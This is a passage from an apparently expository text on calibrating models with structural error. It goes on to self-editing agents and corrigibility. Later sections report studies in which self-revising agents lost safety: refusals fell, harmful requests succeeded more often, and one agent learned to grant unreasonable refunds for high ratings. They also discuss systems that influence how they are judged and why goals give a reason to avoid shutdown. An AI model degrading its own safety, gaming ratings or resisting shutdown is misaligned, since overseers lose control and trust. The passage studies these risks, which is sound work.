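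More data of the same kind make this worse. In O'Hagan's *Inverting an Imperfect Model* (2015), a set of lecture slides, noisy samples from efforts of 0.1 to 4 gave an estimate of 0.562 with 11 points and 0.571 with 91. The stated uncertainty fell from 0.029 to 0.012, so the true value went from about three standard deviations away to more than six. With unlimited data, the estimate would be 0.565 with no uncertainty.

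### What changes when the model includes a discrepancy

Adding a discrepancy term makes the result less overconfident because more than one value of θ can then fit the same data. At an effort of 4, for example, the actual work of 2.167 fits a θ of 0.65 with a discrepancy of −0.433 (2.600 − 0.433), or a θ of 0.5 with a discrepancy of 0.167 (2.000 + 0.167). The uncertainty about θ is therefore much wider and no longer shrinks steadily around the wrong number.

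But with an ordinary zero-centred Gaussian process as the prior, it still missed the true value of 0.65. The average estimates from the 2014 study, reprinted in Li and Xiong's *Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022), were 0.535 with 31 measurements and 0.533 with 61, both further from 0.65 than the best least-squares fit. Under this prior, a machine is as likely to gain work as to lose it, whereas at the true θ it loses work at every effort. *Model Error Embedding with Orthogonal Gaussian Processes* (Kuppa, Panesi and colleagues, 2026) cites theoretical work showing that the estimate still depends on the prior even with infinite data.

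Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan then added more information about friction to the prior. They required the discrepancy to be zero with zero slope at zero effort, and to be falling at efforts of 0.5 and 1.5. The average estimates rose to 0.641 and 0.638, close to the true value.

The weak prior was good enough for some forecasts. At an effort of 1.5, inside the range of the data, the forecast was accurate and improved with more measurements. At 6, extra measurements at efforts below 4 didn't help, because they gave no information about the discrepancy there. O'Hagan notes that the forecast at 6 was still acceptable but that forecasts at higher efforts were worse.

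### Adding knowledge or different data

The informative prior worked because someone already knew how friction behaves. Few people could state the slope of an unknown error at particular points, and Li and Xiong acknowledge that such conditions are hard to obtain. Nuclear TALENT's *Introduction to discrepancy models*, teaching notes for nuclear physicists, calls the need to constrain the prior a persistent challenge.

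Li and Xiong propose a method that asks for less. They split the total error into a part that comes from the model's simplifications and a part that comes from using the wrong θ:

total error = α(x) + β(x) × (θ − true θ)

The analyst can identify the two parts by fixing the average of α over some range. For the simple machine, assuming that α averages zero over the whole range gives an estimate of 0.574. Assuming only that it averages zero at efforts below 1, where friction is weak, gives 0.629. If the analyst knows the exact total of α over the range, the estimate is 0.650.

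All three estimates describe the same machine and differ only because of the analyst's assumption. This is a risk for oversight, because a system allowed to choose its own discrepancy prior can largely choose its own parameter estimate. People should fix the prior before the system sees the fit, or at least require the system to justify it with reasons that do not depend on the fit, such as "friction never adds work", which an engineer can check.

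Experiments under new conditions can reduce the dependence on such assumptions. The obvious one is to run the machine at low effort. If the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, as in Li and Xiong's simulations, averaging 25 measurements at an effort of 0.2 would put θ at about 0.644, with a standard error of 0.01, which clearly excludes 0.563. The pump company could similarly look for a few pumps in clean water. But the experimenter has to know which conditions make the missing effect weak, and some systems never operate under those conditions. New conditions can also introduce new errors. For example, a pump in clean water may belong to a different operator who records failures differently.

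Another option is to measure several kinds of output. Plumlee (2017), in *Bayesian calibration of inexact computer models*, uses a falling ball whose model ignores air resistance. In the version that Li and Xiong describe, the ball starts 8 metres up, moving down at 1 metre per second, and gravity is 10 metres per second squared. After one second the ball is 3.5 metres above the ground, but the model with the true values puts it at 2 metres. Plumlee also includes a false pair of values for comparison, a starting speed of 1.5 and gravity of 6. With these, the model puts the ball at 3.5 metres, which is almost exactly right. Fitting the model to heights alone would favour the false pair, but measuring the ball's speed at release would show that the starting speed of 1.5 is wrong. Nuclear TALENT's *The ball-drop model* includes a version of the experiment with measurements of velocity and acceleration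 as well as height.

van Beek, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior Geometry and Identifiability in Multi-Response Bayesian Calibration*, found in controlled numerical experiments that additional outputs do constrain the parameters in complementary ways. Better modelling of the noise, by contrast, reduced overconfidence without necessarily locating the parameters more accurately. Extra outputs help least when the same structural error affects all of them, or when each comes with a discrepancy flexible enough to absorb any misfit.

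Residuals can also point to the wrong part of a model. *Efficient treatment of model discrepancy by Gaussian Processes* (2018) reports a test with two data streams, one rich and one sparse, in which the researchers deliberately put the error in the process behind the rich stream. When the analysis ignored discrepancy, it fitted the rich stream at the expense of the sparse one, so the process behind the sparse stream wrongly appeared to need work. An automated system that revises whichever part of a model shows the largest residuals would have changed that process, even though it was sound.

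### Orthogonal Gaussian processes

Plumlee's own remedy is to stop the discrepancy from imitating a change in θ. Let f(x, θ) be the simulator. Its gradient, ∂f/∂θ, shows how the output at each x responds to a small change in the parameter. An orthogonal Gaussian process allows only discrepancies that have no overlap with this response:

∫ discrepancy(x) × ∂f(x, θ)/∂θ dx = 0

Any error that a small change in θ could correct then counts as an error in θ, and only the remainder counts as discrepancy. This removes much of the ambiguity between the two. Kuppa and colleagues extended the method to corrections placed inside a model, where a correction can show which component is wrong, and obtained nearly uncorrelated estimates of the model's parameters and its error. They also emphasise that the model then gives meaningful predictions without the correction.

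The limitation is easy to see in the simple machine. The gradient of θx is x, so the condition becomes

∫ (actual work − θx) × x dx = 0

Solving for θ gives 0.566, which is the least-squares answer for unlimited data. The method has identified the value that fits best, not the machine's efficiency. An overseer who sees that a system used an orthogonal prior should therefore not take the result as evidence about the physical quantity.

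*Computer code validation via mixture model estimation* (2026) reports a more favourable test. The researchers simulated 500 datasets of 45 points each, with discrepancies drawn from an ordinary Gaussian process, and analysed them with an orthogonal Gaussian process. The estimates stayed around the true parameter values. However, these simulated discrepancies are as likely to be positive as negative, so their effects tend to cancel across datasets, whereas friction pushes every dataset in the same direction.

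### History matching

The methods so far estimate θ. History matching instead discards the values of θ that could not plausibly have produced the observations. *Calibration and Sensitivity*, a textbook chapter, describes it as more hands-on than the Kennedy–O'Hagan approach.

For a candidate θ and a measurement z, the implausibility is the distance between forecast and measurement, divided by the uncertainty from every known source:

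I(θ) = |z − E[f(x, θ)]| / √(V_emulator + V_discrepancy + V_noise)

A slow simulator can run at only a few settings, so analysts train a fast statistical substitute, called an emulator, to predict its output at the others. E[f(x, θ)] is the emulator's prediction and V_emulator is the variance of its error. The other two terms are the variances of the discrepancy and the measurement noise. Analysts commonly discard any θ with an implausibility above 3, since at least 95% of any continuous distribution with a single peak lies within three standard deviations of its mean. They then run the simulator at some of the remaining values, use the results to improve the emulator, and repeat.

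The simple machine needs no emulator, so V_emulator is zero. Suppose the noise again has a standard deviation of 0.01, the analyst allows for no discrepancy, and the measurements equal the exact amounts of work. The point at an effort of 4 leaves only values of θ between 0.534 and 0.549, and the point at 2.1 leaves only those between 0.574 and 0.603. These ranges do not overlap, so every value of θ is ruled out. The analyst can conclude that the structure is wrong or that the stated uncertainties are too small. A least-squares fit would have returned 0.563 with no warning of either problem.

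Now suppose the analyst allows a discrepancy with a standard deviation of 10% of the output. The surviving values run from about 0.44 to 0.70, which includes both the correct default and the false fitted value. This range is much less precise, but it gives the system no grounds to overwrite the default. The outcome depends on V_discrepancy, which somebody has to choose. If it is too small, the method can discard the true value, and if it is too large, almost every value survives. *Learning model discrepancy* (Gardner, Rogers and colleagues, 2020) combines history matching with a Gaussian process for the discrepancy.

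### When an apparent structural error is a wrong value

A wrong parameter is also sometimes mistaken for a structural error. A well-known case comes from HadCM3, a climate model developed at the Met Office Hadley Centre in Britain. Its simulated Antarctic Circumpolar Current, which flows around Antarctica, was too strong. Modellers could have taken this for a structural bias that only new equations would remove.

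*Identifying and removing structural biases in climate models with history matching* (Williamson et al., 2015) found that new parameter values could bring a climate model's Antarctic Circumpolar Current closer to observations. The same changes improved other parts of the simulated climate, including sea-surface temperatures and salinity in several regions. This makes it less likely that the new values were merely compensating for a hidden error, but doesn't rule it out.

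The acceptable settings for the current and for sea-surface temperature occupied only about 1% of the original parameter space, and finding them required changing ocean and atmosphere parameters together. A modeller who adjusted a few ocean parameters at a time could easily have missed them and concluded that the equations were wrong. So before a system proposes a new structure, it should search the parameters of the old one jointly and report how thorough the search was. A failed search is weak evidence against the old structure if the system varied only one or two parameters.

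### Whether the true value matters

The difference between a wrong parameter and a wrong structure may not matter to a company that only wants forecasts within the range of its data. Fitted parameters plus a flexible correction may be all it needs. In the table above, the false value even does better than the true one at an effort of 10. Some parameters also have no true value apart from the one that fits best. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan call these tuning parameters, as opposed to physical parameters, which mean something outside the model. According to *Why Model Discrepancy?*, a page of mogp-emulator's documentation, the discrepancy has no true value of its own either and is best seen as a tool for representing the gap between the model and reality.

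This is right for tuning parameters, and for forecasts that stay within the tested range. But people also reuse parameters. If the system later discovers friction and adds the correct term but keeps θ at 0.563, every forecast will be 13% too low, because the false value already accounted for part of the friction. With θ at 0.65, the same revision would have made the model exact. An error hidden in a parameter can therefore make a correct structural revision look like a failure, and a system that compares versions by accuracy may reject the revision.

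People interpret parameters too, as the engineer did with the machine's efficiency. Van Beek and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work showing that calibrating for predictive accuracy can compromise the physical meaning of the result.

Extrapolation is the strongest reason to care, though it requires both the correct parameter value and a structure that holds far from the data. O'Hagan's second example is an object that heats up in a hot medium and then cools as the medium cools. He fitted a model with the wrong cooling curve to 91 measurements from the first unit of time. It predicted that the temperature would peak at 19.4 after 5.0 units, but the real peak was 12.2 after 2.2 units. The error in the peak time was almost six times the stated standard deviation of 0.47. In the simple machine, the correct value of θ gives a 50% error at an effort of 10 because friction is still missing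 from the model.

The system's documentation should therefore state which parameters are physical and which are for tuning. A reviewer can judge a new value for a tuning parameter by how well the model forecasts with it, within the range where people will use the model. A new value for a physical parameter also needs evidence from outside the fit, such as a direct measurement.

### What the system should tell a reviewer

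When a system detects a bias, recalibration will usually be the easiest response, because changing a number takes little work and nearly always improves the fit. A system that has to choose between "wrong value" and "wrong structure" will therefore probably choose "wrong value" too often, so it also needs to be able to answer "cannot tell".

A useful check is to estimate the parameter separately in different ranges of the data. If the structure is right, the estimates should agree apart from noise. O'Hagan's slides contain the numbers for the simple machine:

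| Measurements in each range | θ from low efforts (0.1 to 2) | θ from high efforts (2 to 6) | Difference divided by its standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 | 0.533 | 0.2 |
| 31 | 0.656 | 0.529 | 3.2 |
| 91 | 0.611 | 0.528 | 3.7 |

With 11 measurements in each range, the data do not reveal the structural error. A system that stopped there would find a stable value well below its default and would probably conclude that the default was wrong. With 31 or 91 measurements, the disagreement is clear, and the system should diagnose a wrong structure. The check still does not give the true efficiency. Finding a new structure is a separate task, and until it succeeds, the system should not present any of these estimates as a correction of 0.65.

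| Diagnosis | Evidence the system should show | What to do with the default |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | One new value fits all ranges, conditions and outputs, and an independent measurement supports it | Replace it |
| Wrong structure | The best value shifts between ranges or conditions, or a joint search finds no acceptable value | Keep it on record and look for what the model lacks |
| Both | The value still differs from the default after a structural repair that passed on new data | Replace it along with the structure |
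| Cannot tell | Different combinations of value and discrepancy fit about equally well | Keep it, and name the measurement that would decide |

The independent measurement in the first row is essential because a missing factor that never varies looks exactly like a wrong value. In the all-corrosive pump log, for example, a rate of 6% would fit every age group and every year.

The report should also give the estimate under at least two reasonable discrepancy priors. For the simple machine, the two estimates would be about 0.53 and 0.64. With a gap that large, the reviewer can see that the answer depends mainly on the prior, which a single estimate with a narrow error bar would hide. The system should state the range of conditions its data cover, so that nobody applies the diagnosis outside that range.

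For the pump company, the right report would be "cannot tell". New pumps in corrosive water fail at 6% a year, and the log is equally consistent with a rate of 6% everywhere and a rate of 2% that corrosion triples. The company can safely use 6% for the pumps it has, but not for a new site with clean water. About 140 pump-years of clean-water records would distinguish 2% from 6% with 80% power, according to the sample-size formula used earlier for the handbook's rate, though the formula is rough for so few failures. Another operator may already have those records.

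## How systems produce a new model structure

Suppose another operator's records show that new pumps in clean water do fail at 2% a year. Then the handbook was right, corrosion triples the rate, and the pump equation needs a term for water quality. To find that term, the company could use a statistical procedure that picks a revision from a short list, or a search program that builds new equations from variables and mathematical operations. Or it could use an agent that also rewrites its own code, instructions and memory, so that what it learns from the pumps can change how it handles later problems.

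### Choosing from a fixed ladder

Hospitals often use a risk model that researchers developed on other patients. Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues (2017), in *A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method for updating*, propose a way to decide how much of such a model to change. The procedure requires the model's published coefficients and the records of some new patients, but not the original patients' records.

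The models are logistic regressions. Each multiplies a patient's characteristics by coefficients and adds them up to give a score, Z, which is the logarithm of the odds of the outcome. The procedure has four options, from no change to a complete refit:

| Option | New score | Values to estimate, with seven predictors |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the original model | Z | 0 |
| Change the intercept | a + Z | 1 |
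| Change the intercept and slope | a + s × Z | 2 |
| Re-estimate all coefficients | a + b₁x₁ + … + b₇x₇ | 8 |

It compares the complete refit with each simpler option in turn, using the likelihood ratio statistic:

LR = 2 × (log-likelihood of the complete refit − log-likelihood of the simpler model)

The log-likelihood measures how probable a model makes the outcomes that occurred. Extra parameters never lower it, so LR has to exceed a threshold that rises with the number of extra parameters. The steps are:

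1. Compare the complete refit with the original model. If the refit is not significantly better, keep the original and stop.
2. Compare it with the model that has a new intercept. If it is not significantly better, adopt the new intercept and stop.
3. Compare it with the model that has a new intercept and slope. If it is not significantly better, adopt those two values. Otherwise, adopt the complete refit.

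If the original model is right, the first comparison rejects it by mistake about 5% of the time. The later comparisons cannot add to this error rate because they run only after the first has rejected the original. By contrast, running three separate tests and updating the model if any of them rejects it could produce unnecessary updates up to 15% of the time.

One of the paper's examples is a model that predicts whether a prostate cancer is indolent, meaning unlikely to cause harm. Its developers used data from 409 clinical patients, 20% of whom had an indolent cancer. Among 278 men from a screening programme, 49% had one, and the model's forecasts were far too low. The likelihood ratio statistic was 326 in the first comparison, well above the threshold of 15.5. In the second it was 7.3, below the threshold of 14.1, so the procedure stopped and changed only the intercept, adding 2.58. This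 multiplies every man's odds by about 13, so a forecast of 10% becomes 59%.

After correction for overfitting, the complete refit explained less of the variation than the version with a new intercept (an R² of 0.21 against 0.25). A hospital that had compared the complete refit only with the original would have found a highly significant improvement and mistakenly adopted all eight new values. One coefficient also changed sign in the refit, from −0.30 to 0.37. The change was probably noise, but a reviewer might have spent time looking for a medical reason for it.

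The closed testing procedure chooses a complete refit when the data support it, as with 822 patients with brain injuries and 2,019 children with fever. Refitting raised the c-statistic, which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, by only 0.01 in both cases. In *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, closed testing updated the model less often than every other updating strategy. With quarterly updates, the strategies that always updated did so 24 times.

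None of the four options goes beyond recalibration, because they all keep the same predictors and form of equation. Vergouwe and colleagues did not include an option to add predictors, which would be a structural revision, because their samples were fairly small. *Update and, internal and temporal-validation of the FRANCE-2 and ACC-TAVI early-mortality prediction*, which applies the procedure to Dutch heart-valve patients, also excludes adding predictors.

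A ladder typically fails because it doesn't include the right revision. Suppose half the company's pumps of every age stand in corrosive water, where new pumps fail at 3%, and half in clean water, where they fail at 1%. The original equation forecasts 2% for all new pumps, which is the correct average. Re-estimating r and b would return almost the same values, so the first comparison would find no improvement and the company would keep the old model. Its forecasts for new pumps would remain a third too low in corrosive water and double the true rate in clean water.

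People can add a structural option to the ladder, such as "include water quality". *Improving prediction models with new markers* (Nieboer, Vergouwe and Ankerst, 2016) found that re-estimating everything else at the same time led to overfitting. Methods that re-estimated few coefficients, or shrank the new ones, limited the overfitting. For the pumps, the company would estimate c and r but leave b unchanged. It would have to re-estimate r because r's meaning changes when the water term enters the equation.

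### Searching over equations and programs

Symbolic regression builds new equations without needing a list of possible revisions. People supply the data, the variables and the operations that an equation may contain, such as addition and division. In the most common version, the program generates many random equations, fits the constants in each and measures the errors. It keeps the better equations, alters them by replacing symbols or exchanging parts between them, and repeats the process for many rounds. The output is usually a set containing the most accurate equation found at each length.

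Take the machine with friction from the previous section, whose true law is work = 0.65x / (1 + x/20). A search might return

work = 13x / (20 + x)

This is the same curve, but the machine's efficiency of 0.65 no longer appears in it. An engineer has to know to divide 13 by 20 to get it back. A search can therefore remove a default value from a model without finding anything wrong with that value, and the company may need to work out what the new constants mean before it can compare them with the old ones.

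The search might equally return a different equation:

work = 0.641x − 0.0251x²

On the 11 measurements used earlier, with efforts from 0.2 to 4, this equation differs from the true law by at most about 0.004, which measurement noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 would hide. At an effort of 10, its forecast is 10% too low, and at an effort of 30 it gives a negative amount of work. Nobody could tell the two structures apart from these data alone, but an engineer who knows that friction cannot reverse the machine's output could.

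Language models can bring some of that knowledge into the search, because they can use the names and descriptions of the variables. Li, Fox and Goodman described an early example, BoxLM, in 2024. A language model reads a description of the data and writes a statistical model as a program. Ordinary software fits the model to the data, and a language model then criticises the fit and guides the next proposal. BoxLM's models performed about as well as those of human experts, and it extended some classic models in ways that people could interpret. The later system CriticAL, described above, added significance tests to the criticism step.

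Such systems are difficult to evaluate because a language model may recognise a textbook equation instead of discovering it from the data. In 2025, Shojaee and colleagues published LLM-SRBench, a set of 239 problems designed to prevent this. The best system they tested reached a symbolic accuracy of 31.5%, a measure of how often the equation has the right form. The best of the newer models in *Unsatz*, described earlier, also failed on many of the problems it was given, so somebody still has to catch the wrong structures.

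Program search has done better where people can check the answer exactly. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses language models to rewrite programs and scores each version with software. In 2025, it found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 method. Anyone can verify the new method with algebra, so the number of failed attempts before it does not matter, although that number matters a great deal for a model fitted to a repair log.

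### Why a large search finds patterns in noise

A more complicated equation nearly always fits the existing data better, so search programs usually add a penalty for complexity. A common one is the Bayesian information criterion, where lower is better:

BIC = −2 × log-likelihood + k × ln(n)

Here k is the number of fitted parameters and n is the number of observations. The log from earlier covers 6,600 pump-years, split evenly between clean and corrosive water, with 46 failures in the clean half and 86 in the corrosive half. Adding a water term lowers the first part of the BIC by 12.6. The penalty for one more parameter is ln(6,600), or 8.8, so the new structure has a lower BIC and is preferred.

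This works well if an engineer proposed water quality before looking at the log. Suppose instead that a program tries 1,000 variables, such as the day of installation or the last digit of the serial number, and none of them affects failures. Each has about a 0.3% chance of beating the penalty by luck, so the program will accept about three. There is roughly a one-in-three chance that at least one of the 1,000 will look as convincing as water quality.

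One remedy is to add a further penalty for the size of the search, such as 2 × ln(number of candidates). For 1,000 candidates, this adds 13.8, raising the required improvement to 22.6. The water term improves the fit by only 12.6, so it would fail. With twice as many records and the same failure rates, it would improve the fit by about 25 and pass. A log that is good evidence for a structure someone predicted can therefore be poor evidence for one that a program found among a thousand. A system that reports a new structure should also report how many it tried, because a reviewer cannot work this out from the winning equation.

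The number of candidates grows quickly as more variables are combined. A log with 50 columns contains 1,225 pairs of variables and 19,600 groups of three. Adams's simulation, described earlier, showed the same problem with ordinary methods for selecting variables, long before programs could test millions of equations overnight.

The penalty also has to measure the right kind of complexity. Boué's equation can reproduce any dataset with one parameter, so a penalty on the number of parameters would not rule it out. Because that parameter may need thousands of digits, a penalty on the number of digits in the constants would exclude the equation.

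### Agents that rewrite their own code

An agent's program connects its inputs to its decisions, so changing that program revises the agent's structure. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* distinguishes this from correcting a plan mid-task, which leaves the agent's code and training as engineers set them. The post adds that systems that change their own programs are not confined to AI laboratories. A logistics company may already have one if its routing agent rewrites the scheduling code overnight.

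*Goedel Machines* describes a theoretical program that could rewrite any part of itself after proving that the change is beneficial, subject to the limits of computation and of what it can prove. In practice, nobody can prove that a change such as giving a coding agent another tool will help, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with a test in *Darwin Gödel Machine*.

Their system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and Python code that lets the model run commands and edit files. The language model stays fixed, and the agent can change the code around it. In each round:

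1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. Agents with high scores and few offspring have a better chance, but any agent in the archive can be chosen.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its code.
3. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks. If it does well enough it attempts more, up to 200 for the strongest agents.
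4. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if its score is lower than its parent's.

The archive lets the system recover from bad changes. Two versions in the line that led to the best agent scored below their parents. In a comparison run that kept only the latest working version, one poor change made later improvement harder.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the agent solved 50% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, up from 20% at the start. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it improved from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agent had given itself more precise editing tools and begun to make several attempts at a task and pick the best.

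The improved code also helped other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19% of 200 SWE-bench tasks and the improved agent solved 59.5%. The evidence that the gains carry over between benchmarks is more mixed. The agent developed on SWE-bench doubled the original score on Polyglot, but the one developed on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score only from 20% to 24.5%, a gain of about one standard error on 200 tasks.

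Both benchmarks have since lost much of their value. The Darwin Gödel Machine team chose SWE-bench Verified because people had checked that its tasks were solvable. In February 2026, OpenAI said that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. Leading models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026. The rise from 20% to 50% is still informative because both agents used the same language model and faced the same tests, but the 50% score is a weaker measure of coding ability than it seemed.

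Scores on the Polyglot coding benchmark are close to the maximum. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Mendel Gödel Machine* that a similar system raised a small open model's score from 50.8% to 93.3%, and that the resulting code reached 96.9% with a larger model. Their agents learn from more than one failure at a time. An agent can compare its own attempts at different tasks, or its attempt at one task with that of an agent from another branch of the archive.

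People still control important parts of these systems. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent cannot change the rule for choosing parents, how the archive is maintained, or the step that turns test results into an instruction for the next change. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made that last step editable, so an agent can also change how it improves itself. Some agents added a lasting memory and a record of their own performance. Improvement methods learned on paper reviewing and robotics also helped with grading mathematics. The main experiments kept the tests and the rule for choosing parents fixed, and according to the paper, its results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

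### What self-revision does to behaviour that nobody scored

A higher score gives little information about behaviour that it doesn't measure. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested agents before and after they changed their own language model, memory, tools or workflow. Safety declined in all four settings, although most of the experiments involved no attack on the agents.

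In the memory experiment, a coding agent summarised strategies from ordinary programming tasks and later read them before starting new work. In the workflow experiment, a search program rearranged the steps that an agent followed, keeping arrangements that solved more programming problems. The researchers then gave both agents requests for harmful code:

| Change | Measure | Before | After | After adding a safety instruction |
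|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Successful harmful requests | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Successful harmful requests | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The new workflow, which would have looked harmless to most reviewers, made three attempts at each task and combined or selected from the results. The selection step tended to pick the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request was often the most harmful one.

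Across eight language models, agents created or reused tools unsafely in 65.5% of test cases on average. For example, an agent might write a program that correctly unpacks a trusted archive, then later use it on an archive designed to overwrite system files.

The decline was gradual when a language model retrained itself, but it could be sudden when an agent learned from memory. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent stayed safe for about 50 rounds but had deteriorated sharply by round 60. In between, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and started to associate refunds with good ratings. A check every few months could easily come too late to catch a change like this.

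These results do not by themselves show that the content of the memory was responsible, because adding any long text to a language model's input can affect its behaviour. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation by giving harmful tasks to agents that had built memories from harmless tasks only. With GPT-4o on a set of web tasks, the memories raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 37% to 51%, while extra instructions of the same length in their place gave 38%. Other models showed a similar pattern, and *MemEvoBench* (2026) found much less unsafe behaviour after removing a memory shaped by earlier use.

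Zhao and colleagues attribute the effect to what the memories contain. An agent learns from successful tasks how to finish a job, but it sees few examples of when to refuse one. Adding memories of refusals reduced the harm, but the agents also refused some harmless requests.

In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) gave AI personal assistants a series of ordinary tasks, let them revise their instructions, memory or tools, and then tested them on new tasks. Self-revision raised task completion from 35.7% to 47.2%, but the revised assistants failed 316 of 720 safety tests, while unrevised assistants failed none.

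That contrast partly results from how the team chose the tests. They searched for cases in which the revised agent failed and the unrevised one did not, which is a good way to find faults but not to estimate how common they are. Across all 3,435 tests tried in the search, the revised agents failed 1,105 (32%) and the unrevised agents failed 833 (24%). This comparison is fairer, though the search still targeted failures caused by self-revision. Changes to tools caused more failures than changes to instructions or memory. In one case, an agent wrote a tool that removed private details only when the user asked, instead of by default.

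Self-improving systems have also raised their scores without improving what the scores were meant to measure. The risk grows if an agent can influence how its changes are judged. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns that a benchmark can miss a gradual change in behaviour even when it records every update, because the criterion for selecting updates may also have changed.

### How much people can know in advance

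The three approaches differ most in what a reviewer can know before the system runs:

| | Fixed ladder | Open search | Self-editing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | A model, new data and a list of options | Data, variables and permitted operations | A working agent, tasks and a score |
| Output | One of the listed models | A new equation or program | A new version of the agent |
| Typical failure | The right revision is not on the list | The structure fits by chance, or only within the range of the data | Behaviour outside the score gets worse |
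| Known in advance | Every possible structure | The parts and the maximum length | What the agent cannot edit |

With a ladder, a reviewer can examine every option before any data arrive. Only the numerical values are still undetermined, and people can set limits on those too.

With symbolic regression, people can define the set of possible equations but cannot read through it. The longer pump equation contains six operations. If a program can combine age, water quality and fitted constants using addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, there are about 1.2 billion ways to write an equation of that length. Many are duplicates, but nobody could review the rest. People can still exclude whole groups of equations, for example by leaving out a variable the company must not use or by requiring that failure rates never fall with age. These guarantees are weaker when a language model writes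 the candidates in a general programming language, because a program can do anything the surrounding software permits.

A self-editing agent offers the least certainty about what it will change. The Darwin Gödel Machine writes Python, which can express any computation, so a list of possible changes would be meaningless. Its designers can say which parts the agent cannot edit, what it can reach from its isolated environment and how long each run may last. The system in *Hyperagents* has fewer protected parts, and an agent that could rewrite its own tests would have fewer still. Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest exploring an unmodifiable component that could evaluate the rest of the system and halt it.

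A company that combines these approaches has to check what the least restricted one allows. Suppose the water company uses closed testing to update its pump model and lets an agent run the procedure. If the agent can edit the script that lists the four options, it could add a fifth while fixing an unrelated error. The company can keep the procedure limited to those four by storing the script, and the program that installs new models, where the agent has no write permission.

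## What a structural change does to a system's goals and its deference to people

Suppose the water company lets an AI system schedule its repairs and gives it the goal of minimizing the number of failed pumps. "Failed" is a category in the pump model, so if the system replaces that model with one that has different categories, somebody has to decide what the goal now means. The revision can also make the system more confident about what the company wants, giving it less reason to wait for approval.

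### Translating a goal into a new model

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this situation an ontological crisis. An ontology here is the model an agent uses to describe the world. His example is an agent that knows classical physics and must keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, where atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined, its goal may not refer to anything in the new model.

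Designers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's inputs, such as a reward signal, which stay the same whatever the model. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory. People care about changes in the world, and a signal is only a proxy for them that the agent may try to manipulate. He looks instead for a map, φ, from the states of the new model to those of the old one. Each new state then takes the average value of the old states it corresponds to:

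new value(state) = Σ φ(old state | new state) × old value(old state)

To find φ, he adds a second map in the opposite direction and looks for the pair that lets each model imitate the other as closely as possible. If the agent translates a new state into the old model, forecasts an action's effect there, and translates the result back, it should get nearly the same forecast as the new model gives directly. Translated states should also produce the same sensor readings as the originals. A program scores the mismatches with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and searches for the pair with the lowest total.

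De Blanc tried this on an agent whose model of the world is a corridor of four squares and whose goal is to be at the right end. The agent can detect only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its model is then replaced with one that has five squares. The best of ten searches matched each end of the old corridor with the same end of the new one, and split the new middle square about evenly between the two old inner squares. The right end kept its value of 1 and the other squares got 0, as one would hope.

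This goal was easy to translate because the right end has its own sensor reading. If the agent's goal had been to stand in the third of the four old squares, the same map would give a value of 1 to the fourth new square and about 0.5 to the middle one, which the programmer may or may not have wanted.

A category that splits in two causes more trouble. Suppose the old pump model has two states, working and failed, with a penalty of 1 for each failed pump. Each month 2% of pumps fail, and the crew repairs them all before the next month. The new model divides failed pumps into leaking and burst ones. Both kinds stop, so the sensor reading is the same. De Blanc's criterion then has an exact solution:

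| New state | Share of pumps | Matching old state | Translated penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 98% | Working | 0 |
| Leaking | 1.5% | Failed | 1 |
| Burst | 0.5% | Failed | 1 |

In the other direction, a failed pump becomes a leaking one with probability 0.75 and a burst one with probability 0.25. The two models then reproduce each other's behavior exactly, so no other map could improve the match. But a burst that floods a street might cost the company a hundred times as much as a leak, and a system with the translated goal would accept one extra burst to prevent two leaks. If leaking pumps kept running instead, the old model would have counted them as working, so the map would match them with working pumps and the translated goal would not penalize leaks.

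More data would not help, because the old goal did not distinguish leaks from bursts. Someone at the company has to set a penalty for each, and the system should ask for new penalties whenever a revision splits a category that its goal depends on.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it is computationally intractable for large models. He also suggests that programmers could define the goal in one model they understand and have it translated into every other candidate model before switching the agent on. People could then inspect the translations in advance, but not if the agent writes its own models, because they would not know the candidates beforehand.

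### Why uncertainty gives a system a reason to defer

Alignment researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people correct it. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Soares and colleagues asked in 2015 for agents that tolerate or assist attempts to alter them or turn them off, do not manipulate or deceive their programmers, and tend to repair broken safety measures. Corrigibility is hard to achieve because a switched-off system cannot pursue its goal, so almost any goal gives a system some reason to avoid shutdown.

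*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed that uncertainty about its goal can give a system a reason to defer to people. In the game, a robot wants to do what is valuable to a human but does not know exactly what that is. It can act immediately and bypass the human, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

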